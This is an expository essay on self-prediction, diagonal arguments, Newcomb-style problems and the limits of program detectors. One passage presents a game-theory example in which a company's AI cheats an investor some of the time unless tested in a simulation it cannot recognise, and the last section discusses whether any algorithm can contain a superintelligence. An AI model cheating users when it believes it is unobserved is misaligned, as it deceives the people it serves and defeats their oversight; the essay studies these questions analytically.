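*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the two methods can also work together, since FairBot and the randomly stopping program cooperate with each other. Suppose it is provable that the randomly stopping program always cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then finds the proof and cooperates. The randomly stopping program either cooperates at once or simulates FairBot, finds that it cooperates and does the same, so it always cooperates. By Löb's theorem, the supposition is therefore true. If FairBot's limit on proof length is high enough for this proof, its search ends, and so does any simulation of it.

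## What does an agent know when it knows the verdict about itself?

When the four-line program reaches line 4, its memory contains the word "yes" or "no". What this tells the program about its own future depends on what else it can work out. Let us say that a program knows a statement if the statement is true and the program has derived it from correct information. The program might then have any of four things:

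1. It has the detector's output, such as the word "yes".
2. It knows that this output came from running the detector on its own code, so "yes" means that this very program will delete a file.
3. It knows that the detector is right about it.
4. It concludes that it will delete a file.

People can also have a prediction without knowing who it is about. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, describes someone who knows a great deal about an agent's options and habits, uses this to estimate what the agent will choose, and then discovers that she is the agent.

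### Why a defiant program can't trust its verdict

Suppose the defiant program gets the answer "yes" and knows that the answer is about itself. It has also examined its own line 4, which keeps the file after a "yes". It can then reason as follows:

1. If the detector is right, this program will delete a file.
2. After a "yes", line 4 keeps the file, so this program won't delete one.
3. The detector is therefore wrong about this program.

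The same reasoning works after a "no", with deleting and keeping swapped. If the program also accepted that the detector was right, it would contradict itself.

The program can still know what it will do. It has the answer "yes", it knows that line 4 reverses the answer, and it correctly concludes that it will keep the file. This conclusion doesn't change what the program does, because line 4 reacts only to the detector's answer. A programmer could add a line that makes the program do the opposite of its own conclusion too, but then line 4 would no longer determine what the program does, and step 2 would fail.

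A program that hands its code to the detector without examining line 4 can trust the detector and remain consistent, but it then wrongly expects to delete the file.

| Program | What it lacks | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the verdict | nothing | it will do what the verdict says |
| Defies the verdict and has examined line 4 | a detector that is right about it | it will do the opposite |
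| Defies only verdicts about itself, and doesn't recognise this one | knowledge of where the output came from | nothing about itself |
| Runs out of time | the output | nothing from the verdict |

The obedient program can tell from line 4 alone that whatever answer it gets will be correct.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* adds a third assumption, "Co-implementation", to the two behind the paradox of predictability, "Prediction" and "Rebellion". Co-implementation means that the predictor and the rebel actually run together, with the prediction as the rebel's input. The three assumptions can't all be true. Rebellion is false for an obedient program, Prediction is false for a defiant program that gets its verdict, and Co-implementation is false for a program that runs out of time. The post describes rejecting Co-implementation as unsatisfactory, because there is often no independent reason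 why two processes could never run together. A deadline can provide such a reason, since a program may be unable to finish running its predictor before it has to act.

Some agents might defy only the predictions they believe. Suppose a program keeps the file if it believes a prediction that it will delete the file, and otherwise deletes it. The prediction is then right only if the program doesn't believe it. An agent who rejects such a prediction is mistaken but doesn't contradict herself, though Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, regard her as inconsistent because she disbelieves something true. She could also form no opinion. An observer can know that the prediction is right, but the agent can't. Hájek uses Roy Sorensen's word "blindspot" for statements like this. A more familiar example is "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", which may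 be true of a person who can't rationally believe it.

### Machines that know themselves

The defiant program can't rely on its detector because the detector is wrong. Even a machine that is right about everything may be unable to know that it is. Logicians study this with an idealised machine that forever prints sentences about arithmetic and about its own knowledge. The machine counts as knowing a sentence if it eventually prints it. It also knows whatever follows logically from what it knows, and when it knows a sentence, it knows that it knows it.

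Write Kφ for "the machine knows φ". We can then define two kinds of self-knowledge:

- The machine knows its own truthfulness if it knows "if Kφ, then φ" for every sentence φ.
- The machine knows its own code if, for some particular program m, it knows "Kφ exactly when program m prints φ" for every sentence φ.

Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, reports a proof by the logician William Reinhardt that a truthful machine can't have both. A short argument shows why. Let d be a program that searches everything program m prints, and stops if it finds the sentence "d runs for ever". (The recursion theorem allows d to refer to itself.) A machine with both kinds of self-knowledge could reason as follows:

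1. Suppose the machine knows "d runs for ever". Then program m prints this sentence, so d finds it and stops.
2. But whatever the machine knows is true, so d runs for ever. This is a contradiction, so the machine doesn't know the sentence.
3. Program m therefore never prints the sentence, and d runs for ever.

The machine has derived "d runs for ever", so it prints the sentence. Then d finds it and stops, so the sentence is false and the machine isn't truthful.

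This is a version of the knower paradox, which the philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. They arrived at it from a puzzle about a prisoner who learns that he will be hanged on a day he can't know in advance. A common version uses the sentence "The agent does not know that this sentence is true." If she knew it, it would be true, and so she wouldn't know it. This contradiction proves that she doesn't know it, which makes the sentence true. But she can follow this proof, so she does know it.

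The paradox assumes that whatever the agent knows is true, that she knows this about herself, and that she knows whatever follows from what she knows. It also assumes that she can understand that the sentence is about her own knowledge. For the machine, the corresponding sentence is "d runs for ever", which is true exactly when the machine doesn't know it. The machine can work this out only if it knows that d searches the machine's own output.

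Alexander constructs a truthful machine that knows its own code but not its own truthfulness. For each number n, he writes down axioms that include arithmetic, basic principles of logic and knowledge, and the statement that the machine knows exactly what program n prints. Some program f(n) prints everything that follows from these axioms. By the recursion theorem, some program n prints the same sentences as f(n). For this n, the statement about the machine's code is correct. Alexander shows that the other axioms are also true, so everything the machine knows is true.

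The axioms don't include the general statement that whatever the machine knows is true, and the argument about d shows that it can't follow from them. By Löb's theorem, the machine knows "if the machine knows φ, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it already knows.

Timothy Carlson found the other way out in 2000, when he proved a conjecture of Reinhardt's. As Alexander explains, Carlson showed that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, as long as it doesn't know which code. This machine can't complete the argument about d, because it can't tell whether the output d searches is its own or another machine's.

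Alexander's machine can recognise a verdict as its own but doesn't know that its verdicts are always right. Carlson's machine knows that its verdicts are always right but wouldn't recognise its own code if shown it.

A machine can know both another machine's code and that the other machine is truthful. Alexander describes series of machines in which each knows the code of all the others and knows that the machines ranked below it are truthful. Two machines can't know both things about each other. If they could, the first machine could find its own code and a guarantee of its own truthfulness in the second machine's output, and it would accept both because it knows that the second machine is truthful. It would then know both things about itself, which is impossible.

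### Giving odds on one's own choice

Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent who is still deliberating can assign a probability to her own choice, such as a 70 per cent chance that she will order red wine. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that she shouldn't, a thesis known by his slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the thesis that deliberation crowds out self-prediction. On the weak version, an agent doesn't assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any option she is choosing among. On the strong version, she assigns them no probabilities at all. Both versions allow others to predict her choice, and Levi also allowed her to predict her own later choices.

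Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argued that the probabilities an agent assigns to her own acts have no use. She considers what each act is likely to lead to and how much she would like the results, then picks the act she likes most, however improbable it was. If someone says he is unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, Spohn takes him to be predicting his circumstances, namely that the weather will probably be cold and that nobody is likely to offer him 1,000 marks to wear them.

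Rabinowicz's second argument concerns bets. If someone is willing to pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays 1 dollar if it rains, we can infer that her probability of rain is 70 per cent. He gives an example where this method fails for her own acts. Suppose she prefers B to A, but would prefer A if it brought her an extra gain of more than 4. If a bet on A costs 10 and pays 15, she can gain 5 by taking the bet and doing A, so she takes it. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, she can gain only 2, so she refuses. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, so her willingness to bet doesn't reveal a probability.

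Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses bets differently. Suppose an agent prefers option A to option B, and someone offers her a bet that pays 100 if she does A. She can guarantee a win by doing A, so she should accept any price up to 100. If her betting price measures her probability, she is certain that she will do A, and B is no longer a real possibility for her. But principles of rational choice are supposed to rule out bad options that are still open, and here none are left. Levi thinks probabilities for one's own options are either useless in deliberation or make the principles of choice empty, though he doesn't claim they are contradictory.

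Rabinowicz replies that the agent may be willing to take the bet and do A together, but not to take the bet on its own. Similarly, a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi answers that in his example the agent controls both parts, so she has no such doubt.

Even if Levi is right about this, he has shown only that bets are a bad way to measure these probabilities. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. But if he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, he would expect to lie awake worrying about it, so the bet would change the probability it is supposed to measure. As a partial remedy, Rabinowicz suggests having the agent commit to a price before she learns whether she must buy or sell the bet. If she has no idea which it will be, the commitment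 gives her no motive to do A or avoid it. If she also judges the deal by its worst case, she will accept only a price that matches her probability. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is rare.

Rabinowicz also finds uses for these probabilities. An agent can save time by giving little thought to an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose. They also help explain why the man in Death in Damascus can't settle on a city, since leaning towards either one makes it more likely that Death is waiting there.

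Hájek finds another gap in Levi's argument. Someone can be certain that she will choose rationally without knowing which option is rational, and she may be deliberating to find out. Similarly, it may be provable that a program will pick the action with the highest score, even though the scores take an hour to calculate. Until the calculation finishes, the program can't rule out any action. The diagonal step puts agents that search for proofs in a similar position.

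Hájek also asks why a probability should disappear when deliberation starts. Someone might think in the afternoon that she has an even chance of ordering red wine. If she has no probability at dinner, while she is deciding, she has lost it without learning anything new. In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price compare this to an airport arrivals board that can't be read while its flaps are turning. They also describe a detective who was 75 per cent confident that the butler did it and is now considering new evidence. She can remember the old figure, but they think whether it is still her probability is largely a matter of terminology.

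In Hájek's closest case to reading a verdict, an agent who is still deliberating learns the chance that she will choose a certain option. A standard principle requires her own probability for that choice to match the known chance, so she must have such a probability. But this works only if the number is still correct after she learns it, and there may be no such number if her response to it switches abruptly at a threshold.

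### Verdicts and intentions

Vavova (2016) argues in *Deliberation and Prediction* that Hájek misses the most plausible version of the thesis. She describes the dispute as being about whether someone deciding what to do can rationally take account of evidence about what she is likely to do.

The philosopher James M. Joyce defends assigning probabilities to one's own acts, but he thinks that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she will do, such as her past record. Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that Joyce regards her beliefs about her own decisions as self-fulfilling. As she comes to see A as the better option, she becomes more confident that she will decide on A, and this confidence is itself evidence that she will, so she doesn't have to match it to her past record.

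Joyce also says that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do A, so I should do A." *Does deliberation limit prediction?* objects that someone who enjoys proving predictions wrong can sensibly take them into account. However, her reason for acting is that somebody made a prediction and she would enjoy defeating it, not that the act is likely or unlikely. Liu and Price make a similar distinction about a person who acts to prove her own earlier prediction right.

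Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Joyce counts a developing intention as a kind of belief, whereas Levi reserves "prediction" for beliefs based on ordinary evidence. In 1929 Frank Ramsey had distinguished trying to discover whether something is true from having the power to make it true. Liu and Price imagine a man whose phone assistant estimates his next choice from his purchases and restaurant bookings. The man and his phone together have probabilities for his current options, even if he has none himself. The four-line program resembles this pair, with the detector as the phone.

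*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) separates verdicts from intentions by the questions they answer. A tennis player can ask whether she will lose a match, look for evidence such as her opponent's skill, and arrive at a prediction. She can also ask whether to lose it, consider reasons such as saving her strength, and form an intention. She may expect to lose in both cases.

A detector's verdict answers the first kind of question. Storing "yes" in memory doesn't delete a file, because line 4 still has to select an action. If the program then keeps the file, the verdict was false. If a person intends to delete a file but presses the wrong key and keeps it, she has failed to carry out her intention, but the intention wasn't false.

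An agent can predict its own decision and still make it. In one of Hieronymi's examples, a man who struggles to take morning walks pays neuroscientists to put a chip in his brain. They promise that at 7:30 every day it will make him decide to go for a walk. One cold morning he decides to stay on the couch, though he is still confident that the chip will change his mind. At 7:30 he thinks that he may as well go, and he does. His confidence didn't get him off the couch, because he still had to decide, and it didn't prevent him from deciding.

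Hieronymi argues that deciding is pointless only when the outcome doesn't depend on the decision, whether or not the outcome is certain. A person with a 30 per cent chance of a genetic illness may be unable to change that chance, so she has nothing to decide about it even though the outcome is uncertain. The man with the chip is certain that he will walk, but only because he is certain that he will decide to. Similarly, someone who knows the detector's answer can be certain what the obedient program will do, but the program's action still depends on line 4.

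The defiant program receives a verdict before line 4 selects an action, so it can act against the verdict. Knowledge that comes from the decision itself arrives too late to act against. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* points out that a person who always forms an accurate prediction between intending to act and acting can never rebel against her predictions. A programmer can produce the same effect by having the program print "about to delete a file" immediately after line 4 selects deletion. The message is correct, and the program can't act against it because no later instruction uses it.

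## Does it pay an agent to simulate its predictor?

An agent that works out its predictor's verdict has more information, so we might expect it to choose better. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, the choice between taking one box and taking both. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969.

In the standard version, the agent can see 1,000 dollars in one box, but the other is opaque. The predictor has already put 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows this and knows that the predictor is usually right.

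| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. If the predictor is right with probability R, an agent that takes one box can expect 1,000,000 × R dollars, and an agent that takes both can expect 1,000,000 × (1 − R) + 1,000 dollars, so the theory recommends taking one box whenever R is above 0.5005. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. It recommends taking both boxes, because the agent can't change what is already in the box and gets 1,000 dollars more by taking both in either column of the table. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, says that decades of debate about such problems have produced no consensus.

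Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. With present technology, someone could predict people's choices moderately well from statistical patterns, using facts such as their age and grades. Neal thinks taking both boxes is clearly rational in that case. Near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts. If an accurate simulation of a mind is conscious, a person who is deciding can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the real person's box, and if she is real, it costs her $1,000. With even odds, taking one box is worth $499,500 more on average, so even causal decision theory recommends it.

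### When the agent has more computing power

In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of the problem in which the agent can simulate the predictor but the predictor can't simulate the agent. Slepnev (2011), in *Example decision theory problem*, published it under the name "agent simulates predictor". The predictor has to rely on general reasoning about how the agent makes decisions. Events then go as follows:

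1. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out whether the opaque box is full.
2. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes brings 1,000 more, so it takes both.
3. The predictor can't carry out the agent's simulation, but it can work out that step 2 doesn't depend on the result. It predicts that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty.
4. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent gets 1,000.

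An agent too weak to run the simulation could reason evidentially, take one box and get 1,000,000. Evidential reasoning doesn't help the stronger agent, because once it has calculated that the box is empty, it gives this a probability of 1 whichever action it considers. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treat their own actions as evidence about what others will do, which lets them cooperate in ways that causal reasoning rules out. They would lose this advantage against any player whose move they had already calculated.

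Unlike the defiant program, Drescher's agent leaves the prediction true. The predictor and the agent can both finish their calculations, as Scriven's Compatibility Premise requires, because the predictor uses a general argument instead of a simulation. But the agent isn't trying to prove the predictor wrong. After finishing the simulation, an agent could follow any of four fixed rules:

| Rule after the simulation | Correct prediction | Payoff |
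|---|---|---|
| Always take both boxes | both | 1,000 |
| Always take one box | one | 1,000,000 |
| Do what the prediction says | either | 1,000,000 or 1,000 |
| Do the opposite | none | 1,001,000 after "one", 0 after "both" |

The first three payoffs assume that the predictor is right. Drescher's agent follows the first rule, and it would do just as badly if somebody told it the prediction instead of letting it run a simulation. An agent that runs the simulation and takes one box anyway gets 1,000,000, provided the predictor can establish that this is its rule, but it gains nothing from the simulation.

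### Two versions with proofs

We can make the problem more precise by having both sides search for proofs. One side uses Peano arithmetic (PA) and the other uses ZFC, the set theory usually used as the foundation of mathematics. ZFC is stronger. It can prove that PA is sound, but PA can't prove even that ZFC is consistent.

In both versions, the agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields 1,001,000. If it finds none, it tries 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will take one box.

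First, suppose the agent searches ZFC proofs up to some large fixed length, while the predictor searches PA proofs with no limit. The agent gets 1,000,000:

1. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it proves that the predictor never reaches a false conclusion about the agent.
2. The agent's search must end. A complete record of it is a PA proof of what the agent does, so the predictor eventually finds a proof of the agent's action.
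3. ZFC can combine these facts in a short proof that the box is full exactly when the agent takes one box. It therefore proves "if the agent takes one box, it gets 1,000,000".
4. The agent finds no proof that an action brings 1,001,000. It would act on such a proof, and the result would show that the proof was wrong. One box never brings that much, and if the agent took both, the predictor would prove this and leave the opaque box empty. The same reasoning rules out a proof that taking both brings 1,000,000.
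5. The agent finds the proof from step 3 and takes one box. The predictor proves that it does, and fills the box.

Now exchange the proof systems and the limits. The agent searches PA proofs with no limit, and the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length. The agent gets only 1,000:

1. The predictor's search must end, so a complete record of it is a PA proof of whether the box is full. The agent can therefore prove what the predictor did, which has the same effect as simulating it.
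2. If the box is full, PA proves "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets 1,001,000". The agent looks for this kind of proof first, so it takes both.
3. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both brings 1,000 and that taking one brings nothing. The agent again takes both.
4. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it can rule out the possibility that the agent comes across a misleading proof in favour of one box. It can then go through steps 1 to 3 in a short proof that the agent takes both boxes.
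5. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

The predictor in the second version doesn't need to know in advance how its own search will end, because the agent takes both boxes either way. It does need to trust the agent's proof system. In the first version, the agent instead trusts the predictor's proof system, which lets the agent prove that the contents of the box will match its choice.

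However, the first version doesn't solve Drescher's problem, because the predictor in that version has unlimited time and can check a record of the agent's whole run, as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The second version matches Drescher's problem, since the agent has more time than the predictor, whose only advantage is better axioms.

One could defend the losing agent on the grounds that it has no proof that the predictor is reliable. We can't fix this by adding the predictor's reliability as an axiom. A commenter on Slepnev's post notes that if each system assumed the other was consistent, both would be inconsistent. Alexander's machines have a similar limit, since no two of them can know each other's code and also know that the other is truthful.

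### The number game

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a player loses by being the better predictor. A human and an agent that can simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing.

The human doesn't know in detail how the agent works, but she has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that it will foresee whatever she writes and adjust to it, so she writes 9. The agent simulates her and finds that she writes 9. It gets 1 dollar if it writes 1 and nothing otherwise, so it writes 1. She couldn't safely have written 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

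Soares and Fallenstein say that the human player's inability to simulate the agent almost seems to give her an "epistemic high ground". She still needs to know that the agent will give way. If two players each write 9 because they expect the other to adjust, both get nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* couldn't find the game in Slepnev's work and believes he invented it himself. He thinks the game captures something about real bargaining, and that Drescher's problem is a simplified form of it.

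Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied more generally who gains when one player can simulate another. In one of their games, the first player chooses Up or Down and the second chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the second's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

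Without simulation, the second player does better with Left whatever the first player does. The first player can work this out and choose Down, so the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. If the first player is certain to simulate the second and choose the best reply, the second player should choose Right. The first player's best reply is then Up, so the first player gets 1 and the second gets 2. The first player would therefore prefer not to be able to simulate. If simulation is optional, the original outcome is still possible, because a first player who already expects Left has no reason to simulate.

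Simulation can also help both players. In another example, Alice has 100,000 dollars and could let a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each make 25,000. If it cheats, the company takes everything. Without simulation, she expects to be cheated and keeps her money in the bank. Suppose she can pay 7,000 to test the AI in a simulation, and the AI can't tell that it is a test. In one equilibrium, the AI cheats only 7 per cent of the time, and Alice runs the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI without testing it. She gains 16,250 on average and the company gains 25,000.

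Kovařík and colleagues also prove that in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can benefit only the player who runs it. In some other games it harms both players, for example when they can cooperate only if the simulated player keeps something private. These results assume that the simulating player always makes the best reply to what it finds. The agent in the number game accepts 1 dollar because it also replies this way.

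### Deciding before the answer is known

Drescher's agent could do better by choosing its action before it knows the prediction, in a way that the predictor can follow. Nesov suggests that the agent skip the simulation and decide early, using only a small part of its computing power to look for a quick proof that the predictor will fill the box if the agent takes one box, and then acting on that proof. Because this calculation is short, a weak predictor may be able to reason about it.

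The agent needs a rule for when to stop calculating, because in most problems further calculation is useful. It might learn such a rule by practising on smaller problems of the same kind and noticing when deciding early gave better results. But it might recognise that it should decide early only after it has worked out that the box is empty.

An agent can keep calculating if it first chooses a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each thing it might find out. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the value of a policy with a blackmail case. A researcher has a computer virus that, once released, will cost him and an AI agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He can predict the agent perfectly, and will release the virus only if he is sure the agent will pay. An agent that waits until the virus is out to compare its options will pay, because paying loses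 less money, so the researcher releases the virus. An agent that chooses the best policy in advance and sticks to it will refuse to pay, so the researcher never releases the virus.

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, applies this idea to calculations. His agent uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the rough probabilities to choose a policy for using later results. It then runs the inductor for much longer and follows the policy. At the early stage, the agent hasn't yet worked out what the predictor will do, so it can still treat the prediction as depending on the policy. If the predictor has enough time to reproduce this early stage, it can respond to the policy, so the agent does best by choosing a policy that predictably takes one box.

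The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its estimate. If it fills the box whenever it estimates at least a 95 per cent chance that the agent will take one box, the agent can take both boxes slightly less than 5 per cent of the time and average almost 1,000,050 dollars. If the amount in the box is instead proportional to the predictor's confidence that the agent will take one box, the agent should always take one box. Neal finds a much smaller benefit from randomness when the predictor simulates a person three times and goes by the majority. The best plan is then to take both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which adds eight cents to the average.

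Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick". The agent has to choose its policy after the early probabilities have become sensible but before it has worked out the prediction, and he has no principled way to find the right moment. An agent that chooses too early may commit itself to a bad policy because of a crude mistake, while one that chooses too late faces Drescher's problem again.

Nesov also suggests a way for the agent to avoid learning the prediction. The method takes the diagonal step that stops an agent from proving its own action and applies it to the predictor's answer. The predictor tries to prove that the agent will take one box, and predicts both if it fails. The agent spends a fixed number of steps, M, looking for a proof that the predictor will predict "one box". If the agent finds one, it takes both boxes.

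As with the original diagonal step, the agent never finds such a proof if the proof systems are sound. Nesov hopes this makes the agent simple enough for the predictor to analyze, but he doesn't prove that the predictor will succeed. M must also be small compared with what the agent could do, or the weak predictor couldn't follow the search. In practice, the agent has to leave most of its computing power unused until it has decided, just as it does when it decides early.

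### Is the problem unfair?

Some decision problems are unfair to any theory. For example, if a predictor pays only agents that choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, an agent that doesn't get the money hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. Newcomb's problem seems fairer because the payoff depends only on what the agent does and on a prediction of what it does. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* discusses whether Drescher's version is also fair, since its payoff can also depend on how the agent reaches its decision. Suppose one program takes one box immediately, and another does so after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. Both take one box, but the predictor may fill it only for the first program.

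In the replies, one commenter, who had defined three classes of fair problems, says that this one doesn't fit any of them. Another sees no reason to exclude it, since an agent could first identify the kind of problem it faces and then use whichever decision theory works best for that kind. But the agent would have to do this with a calculation that the predictor could follow.

A third commenter imagines a long series of these problems, in which the predictor learns from earlier rounds. The payoff would then depend on the agent's policy rather than its code, which seems fair. But this gives the predictor a track record it lacks in a single encounter. Also, if everyone knows which round is the last, the agent has no later predictions to protect in that round, and a predictor that foresees this will leave the last box empty.

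The problem is consistent, although a commenter on Slepnev's post objects that the predictor can't foresee the agent's choice if the prediction stays the same whatever the agent chooses. The agent takes both boxes, and the predictor predicts this. The prediction would have been different if the agent had had different code, but it doesn't change while the agent examines it. Another commenter complains that the problem doesn't specify what happens if the predictor finds no proof either way. In the two formal versions, the predictor then leaves the box empty.

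Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem also tests whether an agent can benefit from ignoring what it has worked out. In the original problem, an agent can conclude that it should take one box by treating its action as evidence, but in Drescher's version it can't do so once it has finished the simulation. One could argue that the two problems are still the same, because the agent's rule for reacting to the simulation was in its code from the start, so what matters is the choice of rule, and the best rule is to take one box. That is a good description of what the agent's programmer should do, but it doesn't remove the difference for an agent that has already run the simulation.

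### The case for taking both boxes

Once the agent has finished simulating the predictor, it knows what is in the opaque box. If the box is empty, the agent can take 1,000 dollars or leave with nothing. If the box holds a million, the agent can take the million with or without the extra 1,000. Taking both boxes is better in either case.

Neal's argument for taking one box doesn't apply here either. It depends on the possibility that the agent is a simulation run by the predictor, and Drescher's predictor isn't powerful enough to run one. Drescher's predictor is closer to the statistical kind, for which Neal recommends taking both boxes.

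Someone who defends taking only one box has to ask what the predictor would have done if the agent's program had given a different output. But a program's output is a mathematical fact, so if the agent takes both boxes, the defender has to suppose something mathematically false. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who defend a theory of this kind, don't explain how to calculate what would follow if it were true. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box, which is at least possible.

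The disagreement is partly about what to compare. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often say one theory outperforms another without saying how they measure performance. If we compare actions after the predictor has filled the boxes, taking both always earns 1,000 more. If we compare programs before the predictor has examined them, a program that predictably takes one box earns 999,000 more than one that predictably takes both. Causal decision theory is consistent with both comparisons. An agent that follows it and expects to meet a predictor later will rewrite its own code so that it takes one box, because the change will affect the prediction.

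The agreement ends if the predictor already has a copy of the agent's original code. Soares and Fallenstein consider a blackmailer who has stolen the code but hasn't yet decided whether to release the virus. The agent could modify itself to refuse all blackmail, and the blackmailer could foresee this from the stolen copy. But a causal agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect the copy. If it expects to be blackmailed anyway, it would rather be able to pay $100 million than lose $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might spend as much as $49 million to avoid the modification that would have protected it.

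## What do these limits mean for detectors that people build?

A virus scanner only has to judge the programs that turn up on its users' computers. By Rice's theorem, every total detector for a question about behaviour is wrong about some program, but that program may never turn up. Evans notes that a halting detector could still be right nearly all the time.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, tested this on 2.2 million random programs and on programs that run the detector on their own code. He concluded that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. The proof of the fifth Busy Beaver number is consistent with this, since partial detectors settled nearly all the machines. But an attacker doesn't choose programs at random, and some hard cases aren't adversarial. A program that deletes a file only if Goldbach's conjecture is false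 contains no detector, yet nobody can currently certify that it is harmless.

Pérez-Acle also proves that if a detector approves only harmless programs and its code is n bits long, it fails to approve some harmless program of about n bits. Adding rules therefore can't make such a detector approve every harmless program.

### Five ways out

People who build detectors avoid the theorem by giving up one of its conditions. The deletion checker could do this in five ways:

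| Way out | What the checker does | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Accept false alarms | rejects any program whose text contains a delete command | it rejects programs that never reach the command |
| Answer "don't know" | gives a verdict only when it has a proof | some programs get no verdict |
| Restrict the programs | admits only programs without backward jumps, which always halt | many useful programs stay out |
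| Bound the running time | asks only about the first million steps | it ignores later deletions |
| Keep the verdict secret | tells the owner but not the program | it fails if the program can work out the verdict |

Cohen chose the first for virus scanners in 1984, right after proving that no perfect scanner exists. He wrote that users might accept many false alarms, and even some missed viruses, to catch a large number of viruses. His scanner would watch for actions that are rare in normal use and raise an alarm when they became too frequent. His own definition would cause some false alarms, because it counts a compiler as a virus if it compiles a new version of itself. Evans says companies that sell scanners have to balance missed viruses against false alarms that annoy customers.

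A detector that can answer "don't know" needs evidence for its other answers, and Pérez-Acle shows that the evidence available depends on the rule. A record of a program's run can prove that the program deleted a file, but no kind of checkable evidence works for every program that never deletes one. For some rules, there may be no such evidence either that a program follows the rule or that it breaks it. One example is a rule that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. If one report breaks off early, a finite test can't show whether the program has stopped or is just slow.

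Pérez-Acle suggests that a gatekeeper may not need a verdict on every program. It needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none it must refuse. For example, an office whose only required program is its own payroll software can turn away any other program it can't check.

Restricting the programs lets engineers prove that a program meets its specification, which is called formal verification. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions train scheduling as a safety-critical use of this method.

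A time limit makes every rule decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that an infallible checker must sometimes run for nearly the whole limit. Such limits can also help a defender. Thompson had described a C compiler that contains a detector for the Unix login program and adds a secret way into it. Cohen proposed rewriting the login program so thoroughly that the best AI program of the day couldn't recognise it in a given time. A compiler that finished sooner presumably couldn't have recognised it either.

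Cohen also wanted to keep attackers from learning the scanner's alarm threshold, and suggested one that adapts.

An owner can also act without predicting what a program will do. Evans notes that the theorem doesn't rule out altering a suspicious program, or watching it and blocking certain actions. If the operating system refuses all requests to delete files, nobody needs to predict whether the program will make one. Evans sees no theoretical reason why this approach couldn't be perfect. In practice, it is hard to define malicious behaviour without also blocking useful behaviour.

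### Can a program decide whether a superintelligence will do harm?

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the halting problem to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They ask for a detector that takes any program R and any input D and decides whether running R on D will harm humans. Their theorem that no such detector exists has these assumptions:

- R can be any program and D any input, with no limit on time or memory.
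- The programming language includes an operation that harms humans and takes a finite time.
- A program can run another program in isolation, without harming anyone.
- The detector always stops and is always right.

The proof is like the one for the deletion checker, with the harmful operation in place of the deletion.

To apply this to superintelligence, they also assume that a superintelligent program can simulate a universal machine, and that its input, the state of the world, can include any program that machine can run. They conclude that no algorithm can contain a superintelligent program, that is, block it when it would do harm and allow it otherwise.

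Under this definition, a control must prevent all harm and also allow every harmless run. The theorem rules out only controls that do both, since a control that blocks everything never lets the program do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues say that the best we can hope for is a small but positive error rate, which is true of a detector that must always answer yes or no. A detector that can also answer "don't know" need not make any errors.

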